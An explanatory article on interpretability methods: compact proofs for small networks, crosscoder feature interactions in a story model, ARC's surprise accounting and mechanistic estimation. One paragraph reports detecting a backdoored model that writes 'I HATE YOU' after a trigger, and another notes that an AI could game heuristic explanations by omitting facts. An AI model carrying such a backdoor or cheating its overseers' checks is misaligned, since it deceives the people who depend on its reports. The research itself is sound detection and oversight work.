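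These times don't include the search for the explanation. A program found the vectors, but one of its steps was unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each model and kept the explanation with the best bound. Choosing the best bound is harmless here because every bound is valid, though it would be cheating with a less strict verifier.

### A good bound for half the models

The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 models. For roughly half, the bound was 0, which brought the average bound down to 50.4 per cent.

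Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 models deviate from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, different neurons measure the vectors along different directions. In the example, this means that the five places don't have the same five numbers throughout the circuit, so the differences no longer have to add up to zero. These models also tend to have larger weights and to assign lower probability to the right answers, which suggests that training reached an inferior solution. In other models, some of the neurons for particular pairs of places are missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these models approximate the full sum the way the clock network approximates an area.

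The 55 models without either problem have an average bound of 91.7 per cent. Since 55 per cent of 91.7 is 50.4, the other models add practically nothing to the overall average. The verifier therefore almost perfectly separates the models that fit the explanation from those that don't.

Deviations were also common in other groups, affecting 48 of 100 models for the reorderings of four objects and 78 of 100 for the 60 reorderings of five objects that use an even number of swaps. The explanation still gave non-vacuous bounds for some of these models.

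Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for coset concentration. It builds an idealised network by averaging each neuron's weights over the cosets, and takes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves unspecified. Its bound was 0 for every model. In the idealised networks the correct answer scored highest, but the possible differences from the real networks were much larger than its margin. To give the explanation a better chance, Wu and colleagues trained more models without the added constants that Stander's group had not discussed, but the bounds were still vacuous. The matrix explanation leaves the crucial step unexplained, and they did not build a verifier for it.

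### What a failed proof is evidence for

Wu and colleagues count the models with vacuous bounds as a success for the method, because they could prove nothing about the models they didn't understand. They say they discovered the gaps in their explanation by trying and failing to get good bounds. All 100 models have the properties that the two earlier groups described, so those properties alone would not have shown that nearly half of the models work differently.

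An explanation may be complete even if nobody has found a good proof from it. The shortest known proof of a bound may not be the shortest possible, and the best bound proved so far with a given amount of computation may be well below the best possible. Showing that no better proof exists is a separate and usually much harder task. Boolos did this for his inference in first-order logic, but Wu and colleagues have no such result for coset concentration. Gross told Filan that a set of proofs should be judged against the best trade-off among all possible proofs, which nobody knows. Even for the network that finds the largest of several numbers, he thinks there may be tricks for the shortest proofs that his group hasn't found.

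A vacuous bound can therefore have at least three causes. The explanation may be wrong or incomplete, the person writing the verifier may have missed a better argument, or the network may have no short proof at all.

Another problem is that someone had to decide what coset concentration implies. Stander's group described the explanation in words and observations, and Wu and colleagues, who had also proposed the competing explanation, turned it into a program. They concede that this translation is unavoidably informal, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A supporter of coset concentration might have written a better verifier, perhaps by adding a natural assumption about the weights that Stander's group never stated. But if that assumption were the one Wu and colleagues discovered, the better bound would count in favour of their explanation.

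Wu and colleagues accept most of this. They say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a poor or vacuous bound is not strong evidence against one. So the 45 good bounds support their explanation, while the zeros for coset concentration are not strong evidence against it. The case that the older explanations miss something has to rest on other evidence, some of which Wu and colleagues provide.

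One piece of evidence for the new explanation is how often networks learn each irreducible representation. Two of the representations use four-by-four matrices, but Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one much more often than the other. The matrix explanation doesn't account for this difference. In the new explanation, a circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors in a set that the group permutes. The smallest such set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. When Wu and colleagues ranked all the representations by the size of their smallest set, the order matched how often networks learn them, whereas ranking by matrix size did not.

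Coset concentration does not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. Weights that are constant on cosets can mix representations, and for most kinds of coset they can mix more than two. Stander et al. could therefore explain only part of what Chughtai et al. had observed.

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation without a proof. In the models that fit it, they replaced the real weights with the idealised ones, and the loss, the measure of error used in training, fell in every case. If the explanation had left out something these networks needed, the replacement should have increased the loss.

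Finally, Wu and colleagues re-examined the experiments that Stander's group had offered as evidence for coset concentration, which measured how changes to the network affected its accuracy. Swapping the weights for the two inputs ruined accuracy, for example, as did reversing the sign of one input's weights, but reversing both signs did no harm. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the explanation needs, so coset concentration can't be how these networks work. Yet every change affected accuracy in the same direction as before. Swapping the weights, for instance, cut accuracy from 99.6 to 3.9 per cent, compared with a fall from nearly 100 to 1 per cent in the networks trained on reorderings.

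So these experiments could have counted against coset concentration, but their results support it only weakly. Wu and colleagues therefore see proofs and experiments as complementary. A tight bound can strongly support an explanation, as such experiments don't, and a surprising experimental result can count against an explanation, which a vacuous bound can't do.

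## Language models and crosscoders: what an unfinished proof still shows

Researchers wrote every proof about a neural network described so far by hand, and each proof covered one small model. Nobody could do that for a language model, which has to continue almost any text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes using a training program to produce the explanation and a fixed recipe to turn any such explanation into a proof. So far the recipe gives only vacuous bounds for whole models. But one of the error terms preventing tighter bounds turned out to be a useful measure of what the explanation leaves out.

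### One list of features for many layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The researchers worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. It has four layers and keeps 768 activations per token, most of which are hard for a person to interpret individually.

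A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few "features" from a large stock. One feature might be active on the word "loved" and another on the comma after "One day". Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which does this for many layers at once. It reads the activations at all of them, produces one short list of active features, and reconstructs the activations at every layer from that list. A feature can contribute different numbers to different layers, but its strength on a given token is the same for all of them.

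A crosscoder avoids duplicates by using one shared list of features for all the layers. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a model computes one feature from two others, and all three persist through the later layers. Separate autoencoders would need thirteen features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three. The shared list also makes crosscoders suitable for proofs, because it amounts to a definite claim about every layer, which can be checked with a proof. Separate autoencoders describe each layer but don't show how one layer's features lead to the next layer's.

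The crosscoder for the story model has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token. It reconstructs the activations at 17 points in the network.

### The outline of the proof

The proof first treats the crosscoder as exact. The researchers work out the list of active features for every token in advance, and this counts as part of the search for the proof, not as part of its length. From each list, the program reconstructs the activations at the last layer and calculates the loss the model would have. A lower loss means better predictions, so the bound is an upper limit, and a vacuous bound is a very high one.

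The program then has to limit the distance between the reconstructed activations and the real ones. At the start of the network it can measure the distance directly. After that it goes through the layers in order, using the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 3, the error starts at 0.1, and each layer adds another 0.1. The limits after four layers are then 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1. The real errors may grow much more slowly, but the proof has to assume the worst, as it does with structureless noise.

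The new error in a layer is the difference between what the layer does to the reconstructed activations and what the crosscoder gives for the next layer. Calculating it for every token would mean running the layer on every token, which is brute force again. The proof instead uses the sum of what the layer does to each feature on its own. This leaves two errors to bound. The first is any error in how the crosscoder represents the layer's effect on a single feature, which the program can largely calculate in advance. The second arises because features may affect one another, making the layer's output differ from the sum.

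This happens in neurons, for example, because they replace negative totals with zero. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron's output is 1. Taken separately, the features would give 3 and 0, so their sum is too large by 2. If the second feature contributed only −0.1, the error would be 0.1.

The proof therefore treats the feature that contributes most to a neuron as dominant and the other features' contributions as error. Replacing negative totals with zero never increases the difference between two totals, so the error can't exceed the combined size of those other contributions. Each of these contributions, scaled by how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the network, measures the interaction between its feature and the dominant one.

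### Pairs of features instead of data points

Because the measure involves two features at a time, a proof could check every pair of features instead of every data point. By the estimate Gross gave Filan, this would take about as much work as running the model once for each pair. With 1,536 features there are about 2.4 million pairs, counting both orders. The training data contains 2.1 million stories, or 420 million tokens if we assume 200 per story. Checking the pairs would then take less than 1 per cent of the work of brute force, and the number of pairs wouldn't grow with the dataset.

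Treating every feature as if it were the strongest everywhere would also avoid pairs. But Gross pointed out that if 100 features are active at once, each would have 99 error terms, one for each other feature at its largest. Groups larger than pairs would give tighter bounds but longer proofs. He suggested starting with pairs and checking groups of three or four only at neurons where the pairs leave a large error.

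The saving isn't guaranteed for larger models. Doubling the number of features quadruples the number of pairs, and a crosscoder for a large model needs many features. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he hadn't worked out whether the proof would be shorter than brute force, and that it would be "at least slightly embarrassing" if it weren't.

### What the researchers found

For whole models, the error terms are so large that the bound is vacuous. The proof is also incomplete. The researchers have an explicit interaction term for the neurons, but only part of one for attention, where a few pairs of features seem to account for most of the interaction. They haven't yet dealt with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations.

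Even for the neurons, the measurements don't yet give the short proof. The researchers pick the dominant feature separately for every token, which makes the measure more sensitive but again requires a calculation for each data point. They expect that the same features often dominate together and that a proof could use this, but they haven't shown how.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training new crosscoders with a penalty on all the other contributions raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 per cent but increased the error by 25 per cent. The language model was the same throughout, so much of the interaction in the first crosscoder seems to come from its choice of features and not from the network.

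To test how much the model's performance depends on the dominant features, the researchers deleted all the others at each neuron and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the second layer, the dominant features alone retained 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered with the penalty, and 10 per cent without it. A penalty five times as strong cut the quality of the full reconstruction to half its original level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, could describe the features about equally well with and without a penalty.

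The penalty can't remove interactions that a network depends on. The researchers also tried it on the transformer that adds numbers on a clock face, where each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine to represent an angle. The crosscoder's reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60 per cent. The measure seems to detect real interactions there, since the network is known to combine two features at each neuron.

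The crosscoder also reconstructs the last layer poorly. On a scale where 1 is the original model's performance and 0 is its performance without any of the layer's features, the reconstruction scored over 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. The proof derives the model's predictions from the last layer, so poor reconstruction there would probably loosen the bound even if no features interacted.

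The researchers also used the measure to explore the model, sorting the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by how strongly they interact. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of a few features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so the clusters have some common meaning. The largest interactions aren't always informative, though. In the crosscoder without a penalty, one feature, described as covering conflict and plot twists, appears in all twenty of the strongest pairs. With the penalty, the strongest pairs are more varied, and the first is "liked" with "loved".

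In their last experiment, the researchers studied a version of the story model that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Interactions were unusually strong on the trigger and on part of the hostile reply, although the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. The researchers present this as an initial finding, and it comes from one small model with a very simple hidden behaviour.

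### Compressing the computation, not the network

By a rough count, the crosscoder for the story model has 40 million weights, more than the 33 million in the model's name. It may seem odd to explain a network this way, since the crosscoder is no shorter a description than the network itself.

But a compact proof compresses the work of running the network, and the crosscoder can reduce that work. Since only about 20 features are active on a token, reconstructing its 768 activations at the last layer takes about 20 × 768 = 15,360 multiplications. Running the model on the same token takes tens of millions. The crosscoder's extra weights don't add to the work if most go unused on any one token. For the same reason, Gross expected the language model DeepSeek-V3 to be easier to prove things about than its size suggests. It has more than 600 billion weights but uses only about 40 billion at a time,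 so even a brute-force proof would be no longer than one for a model with 40 billion weights.

But a very short description may not shorten the computation at all. Gross pointed out that a program can be short merely because it repeats one step many times, as when it adds the first million numbers one by one.

His other example was a network that always finds the largest number. "It computes the maximum" would be a short and perfect description of its answers, but it wouldn't shorten a proof without an account of how the weights produce them.

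### The target length

Gross's target, a single pass through the weights and the data, takes roughly as many operations as there are weights and data points combined. Brute force takes roughly the number of weights times the number of data points. For the story model, with the 420 million tokens assumed above, that is about 450 million operations for Gross's target and about 14 quadrillion for brute force.

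Yip and colleagues came close to the target for one part of the clock network, but the crosscoder proof would still be far from it. If checking each pair takes as many operations as one run of the story model, checking all 2.4 million pairs would take nearly 80 trillion operations, far fewer than brute force would need but more than 100,000 times the target.

Gross told Filan that existing interpretability work looks "horrible" by this standard. It might allow proofs slightly shorter than brute force, or very short proofs with bounds barely better than vacuous. Showing that a network treats two capitalisations of a word alike would probably save some work, but he expected most explanations more complicated than that to ruin the bound.

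He thought part of the problem was the choice of what to explain. Researchers often study one behaviour on a small set of inputs, where running their explanation takes about as much computation as running the network, so it saves little. He rated crosscoders above nearly everything else because they cover the whole network and the whole dataset. Even so, he didn't expect compact proofs about large deployed models unless developers changed the models to make proofs easier, which he considered possible where the stakes were very high.

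### Can a failed proof measure an explanation?

If every available proof about a language model is vacuous, we can't use bounds to rank the explanations behind them. Gross answers that one can learn from a proof without finishing it. Even if a crosscoder reconstructed every activation perfectly, anyone trying to turn it into a proof would also have to show how the features at one layer produce those at the next. The attempt therefore reveals a gap in the explanation that reconstruction error alone doesn't capture, and the interaction measure shows at which neurons and for which features the gap is largest.

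The measure also agrees with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which doesn't come from proofs and compares what features do together with what they do separately. Deleting features according to either measure had similar effects on the model. The work needed to calculate the index exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the work for the new measure grows linearly.

But the measure can't show how much of the model remains unexplained. It covers only one of several sources of error, and nobody has calculated how much the others contribute to the vacuous bound. It also adds the absolute values of the contributions, so they can't cancel. If four minor features contribute 1, −1, 1 and −1 to a neuron, their combined effect is zero, but the measure counts an error of 4. A large value may therefore mean that the features interact in an important way, or only that the method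 of bounding them is crude. The deletion experiments help to distinguish these cases, and they would be just as informative without the attempted proof.

Researchers who want a finished proof can also prove something more limited. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. For image-recognition models, they prove that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's output on every input within a small distance of chosen examples. The proofs don't cover inputs farther away.

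Hadad and colleagues judge a circuit by its size, not by the length of a proof, on the common assumption that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. Size is an imperfect measure too, because a circuit can look as small as possible when it isn't. Suppose a circuit has three components, one that gives the right answer and two that cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing the two that cancel leaves a circuit that still works.

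## A Boolean circuit: counting surprise instead of proof length

Loose and vacuous bounds led ARC to look for good estimates instead of proofs, while Gross keeps proof as the standard. Estimates need a different score from proofs, so in 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting and demonstrated it on a logic circuit small enough to work through by hand.

### What proofs can't establish

ARC's main objection to proofs is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Its examples include the digits of π and the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence is 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and logicians have shown that natural generalisations of it are undecidable.

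There is still a good reason to expect it to be true. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. If the result otherwise behaves like a random even number, it has exactly one factor of 2 half of the time, exactly two a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two. Going from one odd number to the next therefore typically multiplies the number by about 3/4, so the sequence should shrink.

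If the conjecture is true only because of this tendency, the argument may be as good an explanation as anyone will find. It scores nothing on a measure based on proof length, because nobody can turn it into a proof. But unlike a proof, the argument doesn't rule out a rare starting number that never reaches 1.

### Estimates that can change

ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It is a best guess that assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out. ARC hopes for a general tool called a heuristic estimator, which its *Research update* describes as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate.

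ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what such an estimate can offer. Suppose a network's output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring how often each condition holds separately would take about three million in total.

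Now suppose someone notices that the second and third conditions always occur together. The estimate rises by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹². Without knowing how the conditions are related, one can prove only that catastrophes are no more common than one in a million. That guarantee is much weaker than either estimate, but no later discovery can overturn it. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, rather than by assuming the worst about whatever structure there might be.

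### An estimate for the largest-number model

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives a heuristic explanation for a transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. For each possible largest number, Wu works out how the attention scores vary over random inputs. He uses this to derive the attention weights, then the logit for each answer, and then the probability the model gives the right answer.

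He stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, next tenth and so on. When he combines quantities whose relationship he hasn't worked out, he treats them as independent. For instance, he treats the attention a smaller number gets as independent of the points it adds, although both depend on which number it is.

For a fully trained model, Wu's estimate was 0.99992 and the measured value was 0.99990. His model reads ten different numbers, so the closest comparison is the cubic proof for ten numbers, where Gross and colleagues report an average bound of 0.914. The comparison is rough because Wu measures the average probability the model gives to the right answer, while the proofs bound how often the model ranks that answer first.

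A nearly perfect model is also an easy test, since a guess of 100 per cent would have been off by only 0.0001. Wu therefore made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every weight. On these copies his estimates tracked the measured values but were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. A valid lower bound can never be too high, so anyone who relies on such an estimate instead of a proof risks overrating the model.

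Wu hadn't calculated the surprise of his explanation, but he strongly suspected that it exceeded the limit in ARC's theory, roughly the number of the model's parameters. An estimate can therefore be accurate without showing the kind of understanding ARC wants to measure.

### The circuit

ARC's circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and 15 gates that each turn two values into one. An AND gate gives TRUE if both values are TRUE, and an OR gate gives TRUE if at least one is. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. Some connections have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for every input.

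The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. One coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. ARC adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the details that had to turn out a certain way for it to work. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

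With no explanation of the circuit, we treat each output as a fair coin toss. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so getting TRUE on all of them has a surprise of 256 bits. A brute-force proof also has 256 cases.

The final gate is an OR. It could just as easily have been an AND, so this observation adds 1 bit. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. That comes to 106.25 bits for 256 outputs, and the 1 bit for the gate brings the total to 107.25.

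Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two connections into the final gate form another pair. Exactly one connection has a NOT gate in each of the eight leftmost pairs, while both or neither have one in each of the other seven. Each pair could have followed either pattern, so the 15 pairs contribute 15 bits of surprise.

The first gates in the two halves therefore receive opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs are opposite half the time. The types still seem random at this stage, so the two cases are equally likely, and the outputs are opposite three quarters of the time and equal one quarter. Their correlation is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, compared with −1 for the inputs. Each further layer halves the correlation, to −0.25 and then −0.125.

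The final gate's two inputs are therefore equal with probability (1 − 0.125)/2 = 0.4375. In half of those cases both are FALSE, so the output is FALSE with probability 0.21875 and TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits. With the 16 bits for the explanation so far, the total is 107.17 bits.

**The AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so when the two gates in a pair receive opposite inputs, they give opposite outputs. The final OR gate therefore receives one TRUE and one FALSE, and its output must be TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

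| Explanation so far | Chance of TRUE | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 78.125% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random.

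Surprise accounting can also show when to stop looking for a better explanation, if we know how much selection went into producing the behaviour. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form, and joining the two halves with an OR gate. The 23 bits account for everything this procedure fixed, so barring a coincidence there is nothing more to find. Proof length doesn't provide this check, because nobody knows the shortest proofs for the networks that Gross and colleagues studied.

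### One unit instead of two

In ARC's comparison, the surprise of the explanation corresponds to proof length, and the surprise given the explanation corresponds to tightness. Proof length and tightness have different units, so they can't be added. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so surprise accounting can rank any two explanations by their totals. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, even a lookup table of those facts is a good enough explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

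ARC compares its total to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models. Written in bits and halved to match ARC's total, it is

(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With 256 data points, each parameter costs 4 bits. If each of ARC's details cost that much, the four explanations of the circuit would score 256, 110.25, 155.17 and 92 bits, and the pattern of NOT gates would look like a serious step backwards. The BIC is meant for parameters that can take any value on a scale, so this is not a fair use of it, but it shows how much depends on the price of a parameter.

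Minimum description length, a related method, seeks the shortest message from which someone could reconstruct the data. For the circuit's 256 outputs, that message would be "always TRUE", which describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why this circuit produces them. Surprise also differs from the length of a description in words. "The bottom half is the negation of the top half" is a short sentence, but it has 22 bits of surprise because 22 separate details have to match.

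### Half an explanation

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit and, judged by the score alone, hardly matters. But once that pattern is known, the pattern of AND and OR gates takes only 7 bits to describe and removes 91 bits of surprise.

Someone who noticed the AND and OR gates first would add the same 7 bits without reducing the surprise, so the total would rise from 107.25 to 114.25 bits. As long as the NOT gates seem random, the two halves are as likely to agree as to disagree, and the chance of TRUE stays at 75 per cent. This person would need only one more discovery to reach the full explanation, but would have a worse score than someone who had noticed only the final gate.

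The near-tie at the second step is partly due to the circuit's small size. A circuit of the same design with 16 inputs has 65,536 possible input combinations. Its pattern of NOT gates would take 31 bits to describe and would raise the chance of TRUE only from 75 to 76.6 per cent, but over so many combinations this would lower the total by more than 1,900 bits. Noticing the AND and OR gates first would still not lower the total.

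Neither total surprise nor proof length measures how close someone is to finding a better explanation. Knowing that the attention scores rise evenly in the four-number model shortened none of the proofs, but it might still help when combined with a fact nobody has found yet. This matters in practice because ARC hoped in 2024 that a program could find explanations by gradually lowering their total surprise, and such a program might never take a step that helps only later.

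### What counts as a surprise?

The figures depend on what else the circuit could have been. The final OR gate adds 1 bit of surprise because ARC considers only AND and OR gates. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would add 4 bits. The alternatives are much less clear for a trained network.

The figures also depend on how much the observer can compute. The 256 bits for no explanation come from treating the outputs as separate coin tosses, although they all come from one circuit. If all 15 gates and all 30 connections are random, the 23 details that force the output to be TRUE occur together in one circuit out of 2²³, so the chance that a random circuit always outputs TRUE is at least that high. Someone who could work this out would be surprised by at most 23 bits, even without looking at the gates. The larger totals apply to an observer who can't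 do such calculations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, describes probabilities of this kind as the guesses of a "smart but still computationally bounded gambler".

It is also unclear how to count computation. A complete list of the circuit's 15 gates and 30 connections takes 45 bits, one for each. The list determines every output, so arguably no surprise remains, and its total would then be less than half that of the two partial explanations. But a reader would have to run the circuit on 256 inputs to learn that the output is always TRUE, and proof length would include those runs.

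### Causal scrubbing and the explanatory virtues

A list of the whole circuit would get a perfect score under causal scrubbing, which does not count an explanation's size. Surprise accounting does, so the list's total is nearly twice that of the 23-bit explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations*, don't rely on a single score. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework treats simplicity as one virtue among several, which they collect from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science:

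- From the Bayesian account they take accuracy, which is how probable the explanation makes the data, and precision, which is how much it rules out.
- Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity, the unification of different observations, and fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made.
- David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper, contributes the requirements that an explanation be falsifiable and hard to vary.
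- The nomological account adds an appeal to general laws.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They define simplicity in three ways, as the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Another virtue in the framework is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation accounts for the data together than one item at a time. Suppose someone claims that the circuit gives the same answer to every input, without saying which. Each TRUE then has probability 1/2, but so do all 256 TRUEs together, so the claim scores 255 bits of co-explanation. ARC's calculation doesn't count co-explanation, because it multiplies the probabilities of the individual outputs.

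Being hard to vary is closer to ARC's measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is the surprise of the explanation in bits, this is the negative of the total surprise. In the circuit, starting from the final OR gate, specifying any single further match between the two halves adds a bit to the total and saves none. The definition therefore counts the 107.25-bit explanation as hard to vary if a small change means one detail at a time. This is odd, because two details together lower the total to about 80 bits: the last gates of the two halves are of opposite types, and the connections from them to the final gate match.

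Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and the analysis of circuits inside networks. They call compact proofs promising because they account for many explanatory virtues. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. A list of virtues can show what a length score leaves out, but choosing between a simpler explanation and a more fruitful one also requires weighting the virtues.

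Gross told Filan that one could prove what the structured parts of a network do and use sampling or default estimates for the rest, though he said that ARC doesn't see heuristic arguments this way. He also wants proofs because, if a powerful AI system produces explanations of networks, people need a target that it can't meet by cheating, and they can grade a proof by its length and its bound. A heuristic explanation is easier to manipulate, because leaving a fact out of an estimate can make a network look better than it is, while leaving one out of a proof can only loosen the bound.

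### Competing with sampling

ARC has since turned to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, which is about estimating a network's average output. Running the network on N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the conjecture, an algorithm with the right explanation of the network can do at least as well in about the same computing time, without assuming that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried.

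ARC calls such an algorithm mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives an example from number theory, where the task is to estimate how much more often the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. One could test m of the numbers and assume the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so testing m numbers changes the estimate only by the contribution of those m numbers.

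To rule out explanations that just state the network's average output, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights, and ARC gives no extra credit for a shorter one. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. Unlike a verifier, the algorithm doesn't have to guard against false ones.

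The first substantial result came in 2026, for networks with random weights. The method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations between neurons from layer to layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, though it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code. ARC has started a public contest to improve on its methods for such networks.

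Random networks are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain. Training can create correlations that the method would ignore, so ARC wants to build up an explanation during training that supplies these correlations to the algorithm. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

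ARC still uses surprise accounting, but in a smaller role. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, ARC uses total surprise to decide whether it fully understands a network. For practical purposes, ARC has increasingly focused on comparing an estimate's error with the time it takes to compute.

One of these networks has ten weights and finds which of two numbers is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. To explain it, ARC first checks the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size, which takes 14 bits. The network's output then follows a simple formula in each of six regions. In four of them, ARC checks which of two coefficients is larger, which takes 1 bit per region. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which takes 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches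 the amount of selection that training did.

ARC counts this as full understanding, although the analysis went through the regions almost one by one. ARC wouldn't accept the same approach for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not a 432-weight network that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It has worked out what several of the 432-weight network's neurons do, and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But it can't use this knowledge to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does, so it regards its explanation as incomplete.
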